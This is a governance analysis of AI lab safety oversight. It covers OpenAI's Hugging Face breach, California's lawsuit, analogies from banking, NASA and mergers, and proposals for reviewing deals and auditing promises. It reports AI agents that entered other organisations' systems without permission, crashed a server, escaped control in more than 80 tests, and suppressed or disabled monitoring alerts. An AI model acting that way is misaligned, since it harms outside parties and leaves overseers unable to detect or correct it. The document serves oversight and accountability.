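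The Hugging Face attack shows that dangerous decisions can be made well below the level of these bodies. OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack began within the week. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The power to halt a release did not apply because no release was involved. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the board committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

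The campaign also questions how OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, which requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By early September, OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but it had already restarted its largest training run and was preparing to release the model. It had paused some of its training and testing as Astra approached the threshold, and it was adding protections such as isolated testing environments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. The campaign objects that OpenAI was inventing safeguards as it needed them, when the framework required it to specify them in advance. OpenAI could reply that it did slow down and add safeguards, but staff who wanted to invoke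 the rule would have had no written standard to cite.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office had helped write the conditions a year earlier. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to supervise the company.

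California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. Neither claim, as the article describes them, is that OpenAI broke the restructuring conditions, so a win for the state would not settle how far the board committee's powers extend.

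Bonta blames the attack on a company culture that he says puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, the figure comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI counted and reported the incidents, which is some evidence of openness, although the state also accuses it of a "lack of transparency".

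According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a model can suppress alerts, the staff who write reports for directors may never learn of a problem, and the directors would then have no reason to intervene.

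OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Anthropic and Meta models have also got into other organisations' systems, which gives his first point some support. That would not excuse OpenAI if the state could prove that the company knew its tests were unsafe and told the public otherwise.

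No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The state is seeking an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter most. A judge could require particular safeguards that OpenAI's managers could not waive.

### Risk officers at American banks

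Labs have had formal safety bodies for only a few years, so there is little evidence on whether these bodies change outcomes. Banks have employed chief risk officers for much longer. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied about 70 large American bank holding companies in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Journal of Finance, 2013) to find out whether banks took less risk when their risk managers had more power.

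An index of that power, built from public filings, covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether she was an executive officer, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. Pay was included on the reasoning that a bank that pays its risk officer a small fraction of what it pays its traders' bosses is unlikely to let her overrule them.

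Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and lower "tail risk" during it. Tail risk was measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

These are correlations, and a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this with statistical controls but could not assign risk officers to banks at random. The findings are still more useful than a count of which banks had the job title, because they suggest that seniority and board access matter. By that standard, the chief executive's power to appoint OpenAI's advisers every year is a weakness, and Kaplan's seniority at Anthropic is a strength.

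Other parts of the comparison are much weaker. A bank's risk officer works with long records of defaults and losses, and regulators can punish a bank that ignores her. A lab has no comparable record for the catastrophes it fears most. The study also measured financial losses that fell largely on the banks and their shareholders. If a lab accepts a loose surveillance clause, the harm falls on the people under surveillance while the lab's finances may improve, so a powerful risk officer whose job was to protect the company might well advise it to sign.

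### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven crew members. Foam had struck the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers never obtained them. The official investigation board found that schedule pressure had contributed to the accident. Its findings resemble the complaints of OpenAI employees who warned that nobody was properly monitoring new models. Robinson's call for labs to copy nuclear plants is based on a similar comparison with older industries.

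The investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent technical engineering authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs, so that engineers could say no without damaging their own budget or missing their own deadline.

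NASA created a formally independent technical authority and later changed its form, but the engineers still did not have the last word. At a review in June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and head of safety advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. The two officials chose not to appeal, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July. The dissent still had some effect, since NASA recorded it and Griffin had to defend his decision in public. OpenAI's chief executive can also overrule his advisers, but the public would not necessarily find out.

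A lab could adopt separation of duties fairly easily. At OpenAI, the person who decides whether to accept a safety risk also answers for revenue and launch dates. The lab could instead give someone with neither responsibility the sole right to grant exceptions to a guardrail, and pay her from a budget that the product teams do not control. That right could extend to contracts, so that the sales team would need her consent if, for example, a customer asked OpenAI to relax a classifier.

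NASA's model depends on requirements already being in writing. Its engineers could identify a waiver because they had a specification to compare it with, and they met at a scheduled review before each launch. The official at a lab would have neither a specification nor a scheduled review if the company agreed to an undefined limit on "mass surveillance" and announced it a few hours later.

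## Reviewing a deal before it is announced and auditing it afterwards

A lab could set aside time between agreeing a deal and announcing it, so that safety staff can read the terms and write down what each promise requires. Delay has drawbacks, so the lab would want to know whether the extra time leads to better deals, but nobody appears to have measured this for AI governance deals. Researchers have measured a similar effect in company takeovers, where a buyer competing with rivals must decide how long to examine a business before paying for it.

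### Time and results in company takeovers

Before completing a takeover, a buyer normally has accountants and lawyers examine the target's finances, contracts and legal risks. Failures in this work, known as due diligence, can be expensive. Hewlett-Packard paid $11 billion for the software company Autonomy, then wrote off $8.8 billion a year later after discovering that Autonomy had inflated its revenues and earnings, according to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Why Accounting and Tax Are Important Considerations in M&A Transactions*.

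*M&A Due Diligence, Post-Acquisition Performance, and Financial Reporting for Business Combinations* (Wangerin, 2019) measured due diligence by how long the two companies took to negotiate their agreement and then to complete the purchase. *Mitigating Acquisition Risk* (Albrecht, Boone and Hopkins, 2025) reports that those periods averaged about 143 and 115 days. Wangerin found that buyers who took less time earned lower profits afterwards and were more likely to write down the value of what they had bought.

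Time is an imperfect measure of effort, because a deal can wait weeks for a regulator while nobody examines it. Hurried deals also differ from slow ones in other ways. Wangerin found less due diligence where buyers faced competition, where managers wanted to improve short-term financial results, and where managers' interests conflicted with shareholders'. Any of these could lead to a bad purchase even if the buyer took longer. The Pentagon agreement has the same problem, because the department's January policy pushed labs both to hurry and to accept weaker terms.

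Companies that must buy something by a fixed date provide somewhat better evidence. A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) raises money on the stock market to buy a private business it has not yet chosen, and must return the money if it misses its deadline. Its managers typically get a fifth of the shares if a deal goes through and nothing if it doesn't. In *Perverse incentives of special purpose acquisition companies*, Dimitrova (2017) found that among 73 such purchases, those announced near the two-year deadline performed worse. Leal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Clauses with Claws*, found the same pattern among 1,231 SPACs that went public between 2009 and 2024, about half of which completed a merger. Each SPAC set its deadline before it started looking, so a sudden rival or crisis did not create the time pressure. But the SPACs that bought late may also have had weaker managers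 or fewer good businesses to choose from.

Leal and colleagues also examined clauses that SPAC managers had accepted at the outset, such as a commitment to buy shares at a set price when the merger closed. Late mergers without such clauses had share returns 9–11% lower on announcement. No single clause had a clear effect, but certain combinations of two or three eliminated this shortfall. The clauses made little difference to mergers announced in good time. Managers who accept strict clauses may simply be more careful. Even so, the pattern suggests that a lab should adopt its review rule before it is considering any particular deal, and should not expect much from a single safeguard.

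Extra time stops helping at some point. In a sample of 501 acquisitions, *Comprehensive vs. Speed* (Hennig, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that buyers' share returns were highest at a moderate speed of due diligence, and that the best speed depended on how complex and changeable the industry was. City St George's' *Cautious M&A investors investing in extensive due diligence* reports negative returns of 3% after long due diligence and 2% after short. *Information asymmetry, time until deal completion and post-M&A performance* (2020) links faster closing to better results when the target is opaque. This weakens the case for slowing labs down, since contracts for classified work are among the most opaque deals. But perhaps purchases of opaque companies take longer when the buyer has found something wrong, which could itself explain the worse results.

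Who does the checking also seems to matter. *Due Diligence and Investee Performance*, a study of private equity funds, links thorough due diligence to better results, especially when the fund's managers did it themselves rather than leaving it to consultants, lawyers and accountants. JPMorgan Chase had a third party check the customer list of Frank, a start-up it was buying, and later alleged that the founder had inflated the number of users more than tenfold. A lab that pays a law firm to approve its contract may therefore still need its own safety researchers to read it.

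Buyers sometimes rely on a contract's remedies instead of checking the company for problems. Albrecht and colleagues studied 1,740 merger contracts, 398 of which required the seller to compensate the buyer for certain hidden problems. When buying private companies, buyers with this protection took an average of 57 days to complete a deal after announcing it, compared with 121 days for buyers without it. Across the whole sample, protected buyers were about twice as likely to write down the purchase within five years (22% against 11%), and they were still more likely to do so after statistical controls. The protection often did not pay for these losses, because it had expired or did not cover them. A lab could make the same mistake by relying on a right to terminate instead of checking the deal. Termination was the only remedy that OpenAI named for a breach of the Pentagon contract.

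None of these studies supports a particular number of days for an AI lab's review. Takeover teams need months because they are looking for facts that a seller may be hiding. Someone reviewing her own company's promise is mostly looking for undefined terms. She can find many of them in an afternoon, but agreeing on definitions with the other party takes longer.

### Six steps before an announcement

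The review in the table combines existing practices and published proposals. The combination does not come from any of them, and no lab appears to have tried it.

| Step | Practice or proposal behind it | What safety staff gain |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for which announcements qualify | OpenAI's advisory group decides whether its safety framework covers a doubtful case | A decision right over whether a review takes place |
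| A sheet giving each promise its five elements | Wang and colleagues' advice on how to write future commitments | A decision right over what counts as defined, but not over the deal |
| Access to the actual terms | Professional standards for internal auditors | Information |
| Written objections to the board safety committee | NASA's recorded dissents before a launch | A hearing |
| A three-day wait with an emergency exception | The interval between signing a takeover and completing it | A decision right to delay, for three days at most |
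| A public list of what remains undecided | Transluce's plan to report which access requests OpenAI refused | No formal power |

The rule should cover any announcement in which the lab accepts a limit on its models, lets outsiders oversee its work, or loosens an earlier commitment. It would have covered the Pentagon agreement, Altman's evaluator pledge and the White House accord. It would exempt ordinary sales on standard terms, because reviewers who receive hundreds of contracts will start approving them without reading them. A named safety official would decide unclear cases, so the sales team could not exempt its own deal.

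The lead negotiator would then fill in the sheet, which records what each promise requires, who is responsible for it, when it starts, how it will be checked and what happens if it is broken. The entries must come from the contract, not the draft press release. A safety reviewer would decide whether each element is defined. A blank wouldn't stop the deal, but the negotiator couldn't hide it with vague wording.

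The reviewers need the contract itself, with any amendments and side letters. Some terms may be classified, so a lab that does classified work can keep a small panel of reviewers with security clearances. If even they may not read a passage, the sheet should record that nobody on the safety staff has reviewed it. Secrecy was not a good reason to keep the most disputed clauses of the Pentagon agreement from OpenAI's safety staff, because the company published them the next day.

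A reviewer who thinks the terms are inadequate would write to the board safety committee, and management would attach a reply. The committee would have to answer in writing before the announcement. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to show staff reports to directors every quarter, but negotiations can begin and end within a quarter. This process would guarantee the reviewer only a hearing, because the committee may lack the power to change a contract, and its powers at OpenAI are unclear. It would at least make retaliation harder to justify, since the company would have asked for the objection.

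Any of these steps can become a formality. Staff may stop writing objections if they learn that objections change nothing, or the committee may send every objector the same reply. The lab can check for this by comparing the drafts from before and after each review. If a year of reviews changed nothing in the drafts, that would suggest the reviewers were approving them automatically, though the drafts may also have been good enough to need no changes.

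The three-day wait would begin when the reviewers receive the final text, and the safety official could end it early if she was satisfied. Executives will object that a customer may walk away during the wait, and sometimes one will. A lab can reduce that risk by mentioning the wait when talks begin and showing reviewers the drafts as they arrive. In a real emergency, the chief executive could announce the deal first, provided he recorded his reason and told the committee the same day, and the review would take place in the three days after the announcement. Anthropic broadened the exception to its promise to pause when it revised its policy, so a lab should also publish how often it uses this emergency exception.

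The lab would publish its list of open points with the announcement and give a date for settling each. Anthropic came close when it admitted that details of its work with Accenture were unsettled, but it gave no dates. For Altman's pledge, OpenAI could have listed naming its evaluators and defining their access as open points, both to be settled by the end of October. Journalists and staff would then have known if OpenAI was late. Lawyers may fear that such a list invites criticism, but it also makes the announcement less likely to mislead, and the FTC can act against misleading claims.

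None of the six steps lets safety staff veto a deal. A lab could give a safety official the kind of veto that the Columbia investigators proposed for NASA. Most chief executives would probably resist this, so a weaker review may do more good because labs are more likely to adopt it.

### The Pentagon agreement as a worked example

The next table applies the sheet to three promises in the wording that OpenAI published on 28 February.

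| Element | No mass domestic surveillance | No directing of autonomous weapons | Safety researchers "in the loop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". **Gap:** what counts as unconstrained, and whether bought data is private | Bars independent direction where law, regulation or policy requires human control. **Gap:** which uses require it | **Gap:** what the researchers see and what they can stop |
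| Responsibility | **Gap:** nobody named at OpenAI | **Gap:** nobody named at OpenAI | **Gap:** no team or manager named |
| Start | From first use | From first use | **Gap:** no date |
| Checking | OpenAI's classifiers. **Gap:** which were ready | Classifiers and cloud-only deployment; a Pentagon directive also requires testing. **Gap:** whether OpenAI sees the test results | **Gap:** nobody assigned |
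| After a breach | OpenAI can terminate. **Gap:** no lesser remedy | OpenAI can terminate. **Gap:** no lesser remedy | **Gap:** nothing stated |

Some of these entries give an answer but leave a question open. An outsider could fairly count OpenAI's monitoring and its right to terminate as defined. A reviewer should be stricter, because she reads the text while the lab can still ask for changes. The full contract may fill some of the gaps, particularly in the "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out.

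A three-day wait from Friday 27 February would have ended on Monday 2 March, the day OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new surveillance wording. In that time, OpenAI could have filled in most of the missing details about its researchers without asking anyone. It knew, or could have decided, which of them would do the work, who would manage them and which alerts they would see. It could also have named an executive responsible for each red line. Giving researchers the power to suspend the Pentagon's access would probably have required the department's consent.

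A three-day wait might not have closed the gaps in the surveillance and weapons clauses. The Pentagon had to agree to any change, and a private review would not have produced the public pressure that preceded the March amendment.

The gap on bought data is much easier to spot now than it was then. A reviewer reading the phrase "private information" on Friday night might have passed over it. The sheet would have made her ask what the phrase covered, though she could still have got the answer wrong. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's negotiators had heard of Anthropic's reported concern about bought data.

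The worry about losing the deal was also more serious than usual. With strikes on Iran about to begin, the Pentagon might have relied on xAI instead, possibly on looser terms, if OpenAI had asked for the weekend. Altman could reasonably have considered that an emergency. But almost any lab can name a rival that might accept worse terms, and a lab that always accepts this argument will end up signing any deal slightly better than the worst one a rival might take. The emergency exception would have required Altman to write down the argument and his evidence that the Pentagon would not wait, so that directors could examine both on Monday.

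Under the exception, OpenAI could still have announced the deal on Friday night. It would have added that the definition of surveillance and the researchers' powers were not settled, and that it expected to settle them within, say, two weeks. The Pentagon might have objected to this statement, though it evidently tolerated OpenAI's publication of the clauses. The announcement would have looked less "sloppy", as Altman later put it, even if the Pentagon had never changed a clause.

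### How internal audit would work at a lab

A review before the announcement can improve a promise, but someone must later check whether the lab keeps it. Listed companies, banks and public bodies usually give such checks to internal audit, a unit that is independent of management and reports to the board. Most frontier labs' safety frameworks contain little about internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main choices a lab would face.

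The auditors could examine three levels of control:

- Model-level audits test whether the lab's safety evaluations reflect how a model really behaves and whether its classifiers block what they should. They provide the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce experts, and their findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around safeguards.
- System-level audits test the controls around the model, such as access restrictions, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work.
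- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, how concerns travel upwards and whether the company follows its commitments. They are the cheapest, and their findings last longest.

Most promises in a governance announcement need a governance-level audit, but such an audit can give false comfort on its own. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and written incident policies, yet left known weaknesses unpatched until attackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor checking OpenAI's surveillance promise would have to examine the classifiers as well as the contract.

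A lab can employ its own auditors, hire a firm or mix the two. Its own staff know the company and can handle secrets safely, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may also sell the lab other services, and critics have already raised this problem about Accenture's work for Anthropic. Gomez and colleagues think a mixed arrangement best balances these concerns. The lab would employ a chief audit executive, who would keep control of the audit plan and bring in specialists when needed. Auditors recruited from the safety team should wait before they audit controls they helped design.

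Companies generally audit high-risk areas once a year. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards could describe a model the lab has already replaced. Quarterly audits would stay more current, but they take up the time of the safety staff they are supposed to help. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping annual audits for stable matters such as decision rights, monitoring some technical controls continuously, and adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something important changes. A new military contract would be a good reason for a rapid review.

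Under professional standards, auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. A lab has unusually good reasons to limit access, because a leaked copy of a model's weights could do enormous harm. It can let auditors inspect sensitive material in a secure room, for a limited time and under supervision. Organisation charts and written policies are much less sensitive, but they show only what the company intended. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. An auditor who cannot interview staff or read incident records would miss this kind of failure. If a lab refuses necessary access, the auditor should explain why she can offer only limited assurance.

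The auditor reports directly to the board, which approves her annual plan. Many labs have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already has companies report to the board or an equivalent body on whether their risk controls are adequate. Under the code, each company decides who does the checking. Internal audit does not give staff a decision right, because an auditor can only report what she finds. Directors can order a change, but they may be reluctant to if the lab's founder controls the board.

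### Checking one promise after ninety days

Suppose OpenAI had asked for an audit report ninety days after the Pentagon agreement, on 28 May. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so the auditor would have started in the first half of April. Suppose also that the sheet had defined "in the loop" to mean that two cleared safety researchers would see every serious classifier alert within a day and could ask a named executive to suspend the use in question. She could then check the promise as follows:

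1. She confirms from staff records that the two researchers exist, hold clearances and had started work before the Pentagon first used the system.
2. She reads the written procedure to see whether alerts really go to the researchers and whether the executive knows that he has this duty.
3. She takes a sample of alerts from the logs, perhaps 30, and traces who opened each one, when, and what happened next.
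4. She sends the system a harmless test request that should trigger an alert. If the logs contain few alerts, this helps her tell an absence of misuse from a broken classifier.
5. She interviews each researcher alone and asks whether there was a use they wanted to suspend but did not report.
6. She gives her findings to the board safety committee, with management's reply and a date for fixing any fault.

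If the researchers had opened only 12 of the 30 alerts within a day, OpenAI would have employed the people it promised but failed to keep them in the loop. The committee could then ask for more staff or fewer false alarms. OpenAI could publish a summary without revealing any military request.

If the government refuses to let the auditor see the logs, even with a clearance, she could ask the researchers to answer a detailed checklist. She would then report how far she could confirm their answers. METR relied mainly on this method in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The method provides weaker evidence than reading the logs, but better evidence than a press officer's word.

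Without the sheet, the auditor would have had no agreed meaning of "in the loop" to test. An engineer who attended a monthly meeting could arguably satisfy the promise. The auditor's main finding would then be that nobody could tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and she could ask the committee to have management define "in the loop" before the next audit.

### A team and a board for models used inside the lab

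*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two permanent bodies to oversee how a lab uses its own models internally, which is a different problem from reviewing deals. Labs usually run their most advanced models internally before anyone else can use them, and may use them for their own research. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about this use. They would enforce the lab's safety framework and its rules on which employees may use which models, through technical monitoring and human review. OpenAI later dismissed Mikita Balesni, one of the paper's co-authors.

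The two deployment bodies would work more continuously than the reviewers of an announcement, who meet only when a deal is ready. The proposal also has these bodies enforce rules, which suggests they would have the authority to make decisions. The announcement review gives safety staff little more than a short delay, but it covers surveillance clauses and public pledges, which the deployment bodies would have no obvious reason to read.

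The review and the audit overlap when a promise concerns the lab's internal practices. Stix and colleagues want labs to write a system card before using an advanced model internally. The card would describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and the lab would share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. An auditor could compare the card with what the company has told the public. The team that writes the card could also supply the technical answers for the announcement sheet, such as which classifiers work today and which are only planned.

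An announcement review would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because no announcement was involved. The deployment team might have stopped them. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment broadly, as making a system available for access or use only within the company that develops it, and that could include an internal cybersecurity test. A team with its own monitoring and the authority to stop a test could have acted on the suspicious activity that OpenAI's responders noticed in June. Such a team would need far more staff than a three-day review and would slow research much more, but it would also address greater dangers. A lab could introduce the announcement review within weeks, while still hiring the team.
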